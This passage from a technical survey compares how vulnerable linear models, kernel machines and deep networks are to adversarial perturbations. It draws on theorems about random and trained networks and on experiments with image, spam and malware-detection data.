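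Their main example uses tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical class and darker in the horizontal class. In images of 2 × 2 pixels with a brightness shift of 0.05 up or down, the best error-free linear model has a ρ of 0.1, because it has to rely on brightness. A quadratic classifier can multiply the differences between diagonally opposite pixels, which identifies the line's direction regardless of overall brightness. It also makes no errors, and its ρ is 0.71.

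They also trained support vector machines on real images, each scaled to length 1. Some of the classifiers were linear, and others used polynomials of degree 2 or 3 or a radial basis function (RBF), which scores an input by its closeness to training examples. A narrower RBF makes the classifier more flexible.

| | Digits 4 and 5: test error | Digits: average distance | Aeroplanes and cars: test error | Aeroplanes and cars: average distance |
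|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Wide RBF | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Narrow RBF | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, every flexible classifier was more accurate than the linear one, and the images were at least twice as far from its boundary. On the photographs, flexibility made little difference, and all the distances were small compared with 0.39, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class. The theoretical limit for quadratic classifiers on the photographs was 0.87, ignoring errors, but the measured distance was 0.03, so a higher limit allows more robustness but does not guarantee it.

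The advantage on the digits may also be partly an artefact of the search method. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation with an approximate method, which can overestimate the distance on a non-linear classifier but not underestimate it.

The experiments on networks used convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers, trained to classify small photographs. Training was stopped early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. Adding a second layer clearly increased the relative distance, but adding a third barely increased it further. Widening a one-layer network had almost no effect. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, both had an average distance of 0.3% of the length of the input on larger photographs.

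### Why training may not find a robust function

A network that can represent a robust function will not necessarily learn one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the approximation theorem does not cover training, and that ordinary training does not include resistance to attack as an objective. The loss depends only on the scores at the training points. In the example with lines, a flexible model that relies on brightness and one that relies on direction can both fit every training image, so a low loss alone does not favour the more robust model. The outcome then depends on where training starts and which solutions the training method tends to reach.

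### Networks with random weights

Training normally starts from random weights, and several theorems show that gradient attacks work very well on networks with such weights. A random linear model is the baseline for comparison. Suppose its weight vector has length 1 and a random direction, and the input has d features and length √d, so a typical feature has size 1. The size of the score and the distance to the boundary are then both usually around 1, so an attacker needs to move the input by only about 1/√d of its length, or 3.6% for d = 784.

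*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that many random networks are about as fragile, but the proof covers only networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Later work removed most of this restriction. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covered wide networks with one hidden layer and replaced the many small steps with one. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to more layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) dropped the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer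 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) treated convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

| | Network | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed number of layers | Each layer is a vanishing fraction of the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Less than exponential in d | One gradient step |
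| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | From somewhat more than d up to about e^(d^0.24) | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed number of layers | The narrowest layer exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more hidden layers, almost any activation | Any width that grows without limit | One gradient step |
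| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation, fixed number of layers | Width does not grow too much from layer to layer | One gradient step |

In all these results, the attacker moves the input by roughly 1/√d of its length, apart from constants and slowly growing factors. Each theorem shows that, for an input fixed before the weights are drawn at random, the attack changes the sign of the output with high probability.

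Bubeck and colleagues give the clearest account of why this works. Their network has k hidden units and the output

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x))

where ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and each random weight vector wⱼ has a length of about 1. For an input of length √d, the proof needs three facts:

1. The output is around 1 in size at most, because the random signs make most of the terms cancel out.
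2. The gradient has a length of around 1, so it doesn't shrink as d grows.
3. The gradient is almost the same at every point within a distance much smaller than √d.

Given the first two facts, a step of constant length along the gradient would change the output's sign if the network were exactly linear. The third fact means the network is close enough to linear for the step to work. Bubeck and colleagues make this precise with an ℓ2 version of the bound at the start of this section, in which the relative change in the gradient limits the error of the linear prediction.

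The gradient changes so little because a small perturbation barely affects any one unit. In high dimensions, most weight vectors are almost perpendicular to any given perturbation. If d is 784, a perturbation of length 1 chosen without looking at the weights shifts a typical unit's weighted sum by about 0.04, while the sums have a typical size of 1, so only about 1% of ReLU units switch on or off. The attacker does look at the weights, so the proof has to show that the gradient changes little for every perturbation of that length at once, which is the hard part.

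Daniely and Schacham rely on a weaker property of the gradient. They show that it never becomes small near the input, so an attacker who keeps following it must eventually push the output past zero, even if the gradient changes direction along the way. This is why their theorem uses many small steps. Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term per layer and find that each layer's term depends on the narrowest layer before it. Montanari and Wu need the network to be nearly linear only along the line the attack follows. The gradient at x depends on the first layer's weights in only a few directions, so they can treat the weights in the remaining directions as freshly drawn and calculate the output after the step.

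These theorems use an ℓ2 step along the gradient itself, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. The proofs by Bubeck and colleagues and by Bartlett and colleagues show that the network is nearly linear over a whole ball, so a sign step should work too. The gradient of a random network spreads fairly evenly over the features, so changing every feature by a small multiple of 1/√d should be enough. Montanari and Wu's result is harder to extend to FGSM because they established near-linearity along a line, and a sign step leaves that line.

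In these results, the attack works at any fixed number of layers as d grows, although the constants get worse with each layer. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the result fails for extremely deep networks. When the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network can give nearly the same output for every input, so small perturbations cannot change its answer.

### What random weights leave open

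A random network classifies no better than chance, so changing its answer does not meaningfully lower its accuracy. The theorems show that hidden layers do not by themselves make gradient attacks weak. They do not cover trained networks, and training can change both the size of the scores and the length of the gradient.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) make this objection to the work on random networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, and they construct a network that is much more robust. It has one hidden unit for each training point. Each unit's weights point in the direction of its training point, and its negative bias keeps it inactive at all the others. If the training points have length √d and are not too similar, changing this network's answer at any of them takes a perturbation proportional to √d, a fixed fraction of the input's length, while a perturbation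 of about 1 is enough for a random network.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with the images scaled to length 28, the square root of 784. Gradient descent found adversarial examples for most of the 1,000 test images at a distance of a few units. This is somewhat more than the distance of 1 for a random linear model, but a small fraction of 28.

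### What gradient training finds

Vardi and colleagues also prove that training can fail to find the robust network. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. They build on an earlier theorem about the logistic and exponential losses. Under this theorem, once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly, the weights keep growing but their proportions converge. The limiting network satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of minimising the sum of the squared weights while giving every training point a margin of at least 1. This tendency towards certain solutions among the many that fit the data is called the implicit bias of training.

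In a linear model without a bias term, the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 are good for robustness because they also place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. In a network with hidden layers, the smallest weights that achieve this margin can leave the boundary closer to the training points than it needs to be.

Suppose the inputs have 10,000 features and fall into 100 tight clusters. Each cluster's centre is at a distance of 100 from the origin, and the directions from the origin to the centres are at right angles to one another. Each of the two classes contains 50 clusters.

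| | Distance from a cluster centre to the boundary | Sum of squared weights for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear model | 10 | 0.01 |
| Network with one shared unit per class | 10 | 0.28 |
| Network with one unit per cluster | 71 | 200 |

The linear model has only one layer of weights, so its sum is not comparable with the other two. In the network with one unit per cluster, an attacker has to weaken the active unit and switch on a unit for the other class, which means moving the input halfway to another cluster. No classifier can do better for all the clusters. But each unit needs a large negative bias to stay inactive on the other clusters, and this requires large weights. A network with one unit for all the positive clusters and one for all the negative clusters fits the data with far smaller weights, but it is no more robust than the linear model, because small changes in the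 directions of all 100 clusters add up.

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues applies to any training set of m nearly orthogonal points of length √d in which each class makes up a fixed share of the data. Every network that satisfies the first-order conditions then has adversarial perturbations proportional in size to √(d/m). If m is proportional to d and the points are almost exactly orthogonal, the required perturbation stays constant in size as d grows, although there is a network that requires one proportional to √d. The result holds for any network width and initial weights, as long as training fits the data.

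Apart from its sign, the same perturbation works for every training point. It is a multiple of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, so an attacker can find its direction without access to the network. Vardi and colleagues found in their experiments that it also changed almost all the predicted labels when the training set was much larger than the number of features, a case their main theorem does not cover.

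Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two limitations of this result. Their theorem applies to new inputs instead of training points, and it allows many more training examples than features. The data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another. With somewhat more than k training examples, the trained network classifies new inputs correctly with high probability, but a perturbation proportional to √(d/k) changes almost all of its answers. A robust network exists here too. When the clusters are tight, simply giving each input the label of its nearest training example is also accurate and withstands perturbations proportional to √d.

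Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the network with a linear model that adds up the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This linear model is sensitive to changes in all k directions at once, and its boundary is at a distance proportional to √(d/k). They prove that the trained network keeps this sensitivity despite its non-linear units. On such data, a network with a hidden layer can be much more robust than a linear model, but gradient flow produces one that is about as fragile, up to a constant factor.

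Neither theorem proves that FGSM or PGD finds the damaging perturbation. The network with one shared unit per class shows how a gradient attack can miss it. If the negative unit is slightly inactive at a positive input, the gradient contains only the positive unit's weights. An ℓ2 attack that follows this gradient lowers the score until the positive unit switches off. With both units inactive, the score and the gradient are zero, so the attack stops at a tie. A better perturbation of length just over 10 would also have switched on the negative unit. A random start has close to an even chance of revealing it.

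The theorems on trained networks assume one hidden layer, ℓ2 perturbations, idealised training that continues indefinitely, and data with a very regular structure. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether deep networks stay nearly linear after training, which would make them fragile for the same reason as random networks. For deep networks used in practice, the evidence on this comes from measuring how the input gradient changes.

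## Experiments on images: linear models, kernels and deep networks compared

Researchers can test the claim directly by training a linear model and a deep network on the same images and attacking both with the same budget. The paper that introduced FGSM includes an early comparison of this kind, in which the linear model did slightly worse. Later work shows how much such results depend on the attack, the budget and the training.

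### The comparison in the FGSM paper

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to attack several undefended MNIST digit classifiers. They argued that a classifier should tolerate changes of this size because almost every MNIST pixel is either black or white and people can still read the altered digits.

The linear model was a shallow softmax model, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes by computing one weighted sum per class and turning the sums into probabilities. The deep model was a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The experiments also included attacks on a shallow RBF network, which has no hidden layers but isn't linear, because the probability it gives to a class falls as the input moves away from a learned centre.

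| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax model (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The maxout network's error rate was 10.5 percentage points lower than the linear model's, but a model that guessed at random would get 90% of the digits wrong, so neither model kept any useful accuracy. A smaller ε would have separated them better, but Goodfellow and colleagues gave these error rates for only one value.

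The models also differed in accuracy before the attack. A maxout network of this kind misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits. If the softmax model misclassified 8%, which would be typical for a linear model on MNIST, the attack lowered its accuracy by 92 percentage points and the network's by 88.

FGSM takes only one step, so the maxout network's 10.5-point advantage may not reflect real robustness. The attack may have missed a damaging change on up to 0.1% of the digits for the softmax model and up to 10.6% for the maxout network. The network's true advantage could therefore be anywhere from slightly below zero to 10.6 points.

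Other undefended networks did worse than the single maxout network. A group of twelve maxout networks, with their outputs averaged, misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted the whole group. A multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which learns to model the digits as well as their labels, misclassified 97.5%. The error rates of these networks thus differed by almost as much as those of a linear model and a maxout network.

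The network's higher confidence in its mistakes is weak evidence that it was more fragile, because multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant greater than 1 raises its confidence without changing any of its answers.

The RBF network had the lowest error rate on attacked digits, 55.4%, although it had no hidden layers. Its average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits and much lower on the attacked digits it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues did not give its error rate on unaltered digits, so we can't say how much of the error the attack caused. They also tried deeper RBF networks, but every version that resisted the attack fitted its training data poorly.

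Goodfellow and colleagues tested a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 87.15% of the images at ε = 0.1. They gave no figure for a linear model on this dataset.

### How far the linear result depends on training

A linear model's vulnerability also depends on how it is trained. Besides the regularised model described earlier, Galloway and colleagues tested several other linear models on telling 3s from 7s, where FGSM is exact.

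| Linear model for 3s and 7s | Error without attack | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7 as the weights, no further training | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| The same starting weights, then training with a penalty on squared weights | about 4% | 59% |
| Random starting weights, strong penalty on squared weights | about 4% | 64% |
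| Random starting weights, strong penalty on absolute weights | about 4% | 43% |

With a penalty on absolute weights about ten times as strong as in the last row, the error rate under FGSM fell to 25%. Error rates for linear models on the same task and at the same budget ranged from 25% to 99%. This 74-point range is about seven times the gap between the softmax model and the maxout network, although the two comparisons use different tasks.

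The penalties help by discouraging the model from putting weight on pixels that carry little information about the digit but that an ℓ∞ attacker can still exploit, not simply by making the weights smaller.

Galloway and colleagues warned against reading too much into these figures. They doubted that the model with a 25% error rate was robust in general, and they recommended measuring how accuracy declines over a range of budgets and under several attacks. They also disputed that people can still read digits after a change of 0.25. The attack on their regularised model added a faint 3 to each 7 and a faint 7 to each 3, and they judged the results ambiguous to human eyes.

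### Deep networks under one step and under many

Mądry and colleagues studied how a network's size affects its robustness. On MNIST, they started with a very small convolutional network and repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network, whose layers add their output to their input, with a version ten times as wide. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

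With ordinary training, larger networks kept more accuracy under single-step attacks, especially with smaller perturbations. Mądry and colleagues did not claim this for PGD. The benefit was also limited in absolute terms, since FGSM reduced the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found a clear difference between one-step and multi-step attacks in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. They attacked ordinarily trained networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet consists of reduced-size photographs of many kinds of objects. The column for corrected FGSM gives the results after they repaired two faults in how the attack uses the gradient.

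| Network and images | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | Corrected FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 84.75% | 19.50% | 8.74% | 2.55% |
| 28-layer WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.65% | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% |
| 28-layer WideResNet, SVHN | 95.42% | 49.74% | 34.30% | 4.06% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 50.32% | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% |
| 50-layer WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 57.24% | 19.78% | 2.88% | 2.02% |

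The SVHN network seems to keep about half of its accuracy under FGSM but keeps almost none under PGD. The larger CIFAR-10 network classified two images in 10,000 correctly after PGD, even though the attack computed only nine gradients per image.

These figures contradict the claim if "less damage" means less lost accuracy under PGD. A linear model's accuracy cannot fall noticeably below 0.02%, and the model cannot lose more accuracy than it started with. Linear models might still be more fragile at budgets well below 4/255, where networks keep some of their accuracy. The claim can look true under FGSM, but that attack overestimates robust accuracy by at least 22 points for the larger CIFAR-10 network and at least 46 points for the SVHN network. For a two-class linear model, FGSM gives the exact robust accuracy.

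### Why PGD succeeds where FGSM fails

Part of FGSM's weakness comes from rounding. Lee and Chandrakasan found that, in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, many of the images on which attacks failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks along with the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is standard in deep learning, it becomes exactly zero once the true class's score exceeds every other class's by roughly 17. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

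This fault does not depend on depth, since multiplying all the weights of a linear softmax model by a large number would make FGSM fail in the same way without moving the decision boundary. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected the fault by computing the gradient of the loss for the second most likely class and moving the image towards that class. This should also help when several rival classes pull the gradient in different directions, which can make FGSM move the image the wrong way even on a linear model.

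The other fault comes from the hidden layers, where ReLU units switch on or off as the attack moves the input. In the six-layer network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units. It also changed the result of 20.60% of the max-pooling operations, which keep only the largest value in a small group. To correct this, Lee and Chandrakasan replaced these operations with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, so that units close to switching also influenced the gradient.

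On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the two corrections together closed 73% of the gap between FGSM and PGD. They closed about 95% of it on the 50-layer TinyImageNet network but only a third on the SVHN network. Some of this gain comes from extra attempts, because the corrected attack tried again on each image that had survived ordinary FGSM.

The remaining gap on SVHN is about 30 points. A single step of 4/255 is too crude there, even with a better gradient, and PGD gains by changing direction between steps. Mądry and colleagues found damaging perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient and would be harmless if the loss were linear. They also found that damaging perturbations aligned less with the original gradient as the budget grew.

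A small change in training can alter accuracy under FGSM without producing much real robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan trained the larger CIFAR-10 network with different amounts of weight decay, a standard method that shrinks the weights during training:

| Weight decay | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.65% | 21.90% | 0.02% |
| Ordinary | 93.64% | 31.47% | 0.02% |
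| Excessive, increasing during training | 91.52% | 47.83% | 1.85% |

PGD can also overestimate a network's robustness if it takes too few steps. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network with excessive weight decay had an accuracy of 7.11% after five steps, compared with 0.12% for the network without weight decay. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy was below 0.1% as well.

### Does a larger network resist better?

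Lee and Chandrakasan also tested whether wider networks keep their advantage under better attacks. They compared a six-layer network with a version 16 times as wide, using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The wider network was 10.14 points more accurate under ordinary PGD but only 0.41 points more accurate under the corrected attack. Wider networks tended to have losses closer to zero, which caused ordinary PGD to miss their weaknesses.

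They found a similar effect when they removed weights from a large network in stages. Without weight decay, accuracy under ordinary PGD fell by more than 25 points as the network shrank, which suggested that its size had protected it. Under the corrected attack, accuracy fell by less than one point.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening a network made it more resistant to FGSM and PGD but more vulnerable to the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small damaging change. The paper does not explain this difference. Near-zero losses may be responsible, because the Carlini and Wagner attack normally compares class scores directly instead of using the cross-entropy.

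A network's size matters more when it trains on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks gave every image the same label after training on PGD examples, although they could classify unaltered images accurately after ordinary training. A linear model similarly ignores its input when the training budget is too large. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

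Widening a network may not improve its robustness on new images indefinitely. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), accuracy under attack kept rising towards 100% on the training images as the networks became wider, but on test images it stopped rising at the networks' standard width, although adding training data continued to help.

### Kernel machines

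Comparisons between linear models and deep networks leave out models that are non-linear without being deep. Kernel machines are the main example. A kernel machine scores a new input x by comparing it with each of the n training examples:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²) and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−d/σ), where d is the ℓ2 distance between the inputs. The length scale σ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The score is linear in the weights α learned in training but not in the input x, so its gradient changes as an attacker moves the input, and FGSM is no longer exact.

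Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel machines with fully connected networks of two to five layers, LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) and a 28-layer WideResNet. Their main image datasets were FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of the MNIST digits). They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on unaltered images, so they did not select the kernel machines for robustness.

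The experiments used kernel machines trained with three losses. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error, the kernel support vector machine the hinge loss, and kernel logistic regression the cross-entropy.

The white-box tests used PGD with 100 steps and APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The reported accuracy is the lower of the two results. Both attacks maximised the cross-entropy, so the tests did not include the full variety of attacks in AutoAttack.

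The kernel machines were more robust than ordinarily trained networks on all three main collections. The gap in accuracy under attack reached 40 points with ten classes and 70 points with two. On T-shirts versus bags at ε = 20/255, for example, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel was 70.3 points more accurate than the fully connected network.

Some kernel machines even outperformed adversarially trained networks at large budgets. These are the accuracies on KMNIST at ε = 40/255:

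| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel support vector machine | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | 12.5% |

The networks in this table were trained against a budget of only 16/255, far smaller than the one used in the test. The three kernel machines use the same kind of kernel but differ by up to 61 points, so the type of model alone is a poor predictor of robustness, as it was with the linear models for 3s and 7s.

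Yadav and colleagues say the kernel machines were nearly as accurate as the networks on unaltered images. That is fair for many of the two-class tasks, but on the ten-class tasks kernel logistic regression, the most robust of the kernel machines, was less accurate than almost all the other models.

They also estimated the minimum adversarial distance for 388 to 479 test images from each main collection. For each image, they repeated the attack with larger or smaller budgets to find approximately the smallest one that worked. On FashionMNIST, most images were further from the boundary of kernel ridge regression than from the boundary of the fully connected network. On KMNIST, the median image was almost twice as far from the boundary of kernel logistic regression as from those of the adversarially trained networks. The attack might miss smaller changes, so these distances are upper estimates.

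### Robustness and depth

In these experiments, robustness did not increase with depth. The WideResNet was more accurate than LeNet on unaltered images but lost accuracy faster as the attack budget grew. The kernel machines, which have no hidden layers to train, were more robust than either network on the simpler images.

Other variations suggest that the shape of the score function affects robustness. A shorter length scale made kernel machines more robust, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' earlier finding that images lie further from the boundary of a narrow RBF classifier. Less smooth kernels were also more robust.

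Recursive feature machines are kernel machines that learn which combinations of pixels matter by adjusting their measure of similarity over several rounds of training. These adjustments often improved accuracy on unaltered images, but additional rounds made the models less robust.

A random feature classifier is a network with one hidden layer that approximates a kernel machine. Its hidden units are random and untrained, and only the weighted sum of their outputs is trained. The Gaussian version's accuracy under attack rose steadily as the layer became wider, and with enough units these classifiers were often more robust than the trained networks.

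The kernel machines' advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. In smaller tests on this dataset, the kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of five pairs of classes, by at most four points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. These results do not fit Yadav and colleagues' summary, which describes kernel machines as consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

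*Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) compared five neural networks, from a fully connected one to VGG-11, and no kernel machines. It ran FGSM, PGD and two other attacks on them using MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Here too, the simpler networks sometimes held up better than the more complex ones.

### Could the attacks have missed weaknesses in the kernel machines?

A kernel machine's high accuracy under PGD could result from gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues checked for this with SPSA, an attack that does not use the model's gradient. It raises or lowers each pixel slightly at random, measures how the loss changes, and estimates the gradient from many such trials. If SPSA does more damage than PGD, the model's gradient must be misleading.

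Gradient masking occurred in random feature classifiers based on the Laplacian kernel, so their accuracy under PGD overstates their robustness. Yadav and colleagues found no sign of it in the other models. They also thought the attacks, though developed for neural networks, were unlikely to have missed much, because they expected kernel machines to have smooth loss surfaces.

However, SPSA cannot detect masking if the loss barely changes near the input, because its small random changes then give no useful estimate of the gradient, and it fails along with PGD. A short length scale can cause this. Suppose the nearest training image of another class is at a distance of 10 and σ is 0.5. Its kernel value is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so that image has no effect on either attack. With σ = 4 the value is about 0.04 and the problem disappears. Yadav and colleagues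 tried length scales from 0.5 to 4 for kernel logistic regression, so the risk depends on which one they selected and on how far apart the images were.

Near-zero losses could also have weakened the attacks on the networks, but this would have made the networks look more robust and so reduced the kernel machines' lead.

Earlier results on kernel machines were less favourable. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Wang, which found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. They stress that their own Gaussian models needed proper tuning.

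Neither Yadav et al. nor Zarras et al. included a linear model in their comparisons on images. Adding one to Yadav et al.'s two-class FashionMNIST tasks would take little compute, because evaluators can calculate a linear model's robust accuracy at every ε without running an attack.

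## Experiments on tabular and security data

An attack on an image can change every pixel by any amount up to ε. In spam filters, malware detectors and credit-scoring models, many features are counts or yes-or-no values, and the attacker can't change some features. Studies on such data have found conflicting results on whether linear models or deep networks are more vulnerable.

### The first gradient attacks on non-linear detectors

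According to Bhusal and Rastogi's *Adversarial Patterns* (2022), a survey of attacks on Android malware detectors, researchers once inferred from early attacks on spam filters that attackers could evade only linear classifiers. But the attack methods of the time worked only on linear classifiers and on those that enclose one class in a convex region, so nobody had properly tested other kinds. Biggio and colleagues then developed an attack that works on any model whose score has a derivative.

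Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors trained to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones. The features were counts of about 100 keywords in each file's structure. Deleting an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. Its ℓ1 budget was the total number of added keywords, which went up to 50. They then measured how many malicious files each detector missed when its threshold was set to flag 0.5% of the harmless ones.

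| Detector | Attack that follows the score | Attack that also imitates harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Succeeds almost always after 5 to 10 additions | Needs more additions |
| Support vector machine with RBF kernel | Succeeds less often | Succeeds much more often at some settings |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | Stalls on most malicious files | Succeeds far more often |

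Against the linear detector, the attack adds the keyword that lowers the score most, usually "/Linearized", until that keyword's count reaches a cap of 100, then moves on to the next keyword. This is the optimal attack on a linear model under an ℓ1 budget.

The middle column supports the claim that linear models suffer most, and Biggio and colleagues wrote that the networks seemed "much more robust". However, they attributed this to flat regions in the network's output. The network passes its final score through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it to a value g between 0 and 1, so the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). For a file classified as malicious with g = 0.999, that factor is about 0.001. The hidden units are also sigmoids and can flatten the output in the same way. The attack stops once its steps barely change the output, so on many files it ends almost immediately.

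The imitation attack adds a term that moves the file's keyword counts towards those of harmless files, which gives the attacker a direction even where the network's gradient is close to zero. It evaded the networks far more often than the plain attack within the same budget. The plain attack must therefore have missed changes that would have evaded detection, and part of the networks' apparent robustness was due to gradient masking. On the linear detector, the extra term only steered the attack away from the best changes.

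### Continuous and binary features

In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) trained logistic regression, linear support vector machines and neural networks on handwritten digits and on the Enron emails, a public collection they used for spam filtering. They found that the ranking of the models depended on the kind of feature.

Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for an input x that minimises

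f(x) + c(x, x₀)

where f is the model's score for the malicious class and c is a cost that grows with the distance from the original input x₀. A parameter λ controls how quickly the cost rises. The attack picks one feature at random, changes it so as to lower the total, and repeats. If the final input still counts as malicious, the attacker gives up and keeps the original.

| Data | Which model resisted better |
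|---|---|
| Emails, relative frequency of 2,000 words | Neural network |
| Digits, two classes | Neural network |
| Emails, presence or absence of 2,000 words | Linear models |
| Digits, several classes | Linear support vector machine, judging by example images |

With two classes of digits, the altered images that fooled logistic regression were still largely readable, but those that fooled the networks no longer looked like the original digit. In the multi-class test, the attacker had to get a 1 or a 4 classified as a 2 or a 7. The linear model classified an altered 1 as a 2 only once it looked nearly like a 2, while the network did so after much less noise.

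Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal on the emails. One possible cause is that the attack treats continuous and binary features differently. For a continuous feature, it takes a small step along the derivative, so a flat or misleading gradient can stop it, as happened with the PDF detectors. For a binary feature, it tries both values and keeps the better one, without using a gradient. The network may have looked stronger on word frequencies only because the attack on it was weaker. Trying a grid of values for each continuous feature would have tested this.

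The features also differ in that switching a word from absent to present covers the feature's whole range in one move. The gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to how a non-linear model responds to so large a change, whereas on a linear model the effect is exactly the feature's weight.

The attack's objective further complicates the comparison, because how a model fares at a given λ depends on the scale of its scores as well as on how far its inputs lie from the boundary. Doubling all the weights of a linear model, including b, doesn't move its decision boundary but doubles the attacker's gain from each change, so the attacker will accept larger changes at the same λ. Li and colleagues report similar results for other attacks, including one with a fixed budget. However, they show the fixed-budget results only for binary features, and the only linear model in those results is naive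 Bayes, which adds up a weight for each word.

In tests, the chance that the search missed its best solution fell quickly with more random restarts. For a network with continuous features, though, such tests can compare restarts only with the best solution found so far, unless an exact solver supplies the true optimum.

Bhusal and Rastogi trained a linear support vector machine to detect malware on Drebin, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features such as whether they request a given permission. The attack could only add features, but adding twelve was enough to halve the detector's accuracy from 95%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 550 of the 12,550 apps were malicious. Calling every app harmless would be right 96% of the time, and if every malicious app evaded detection, accuracy would fall by at most about four points. The halved accuracy must therefore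 come from a different mix of apps or from attacks on the harmless ones as well. Bhusal and Rastogi did not test a neural network for comparison.

### Complexity and the size of the gradient

Differences in training may matter more than whether a model is linear. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested logistic regression, ridge regression, support vector machines with linear and RBF kernels, random forests and neural networks. Their data were handwritten digits, faces and the Drebin apps. They made each type of model simpler or more complex, mainly by varying regularisation, which penalises large weights during training.

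Their attack is a form of PGD that searches for the best step size at every iteration. For non-linear models they ran it twice, once from the original input and once from a random example of the other class, moved close enough to the original to fit the budget. The second starting point should help with the flat regions that had stopped the earlier attack on the PDF detectors, because the search can start where the gradient is usable.

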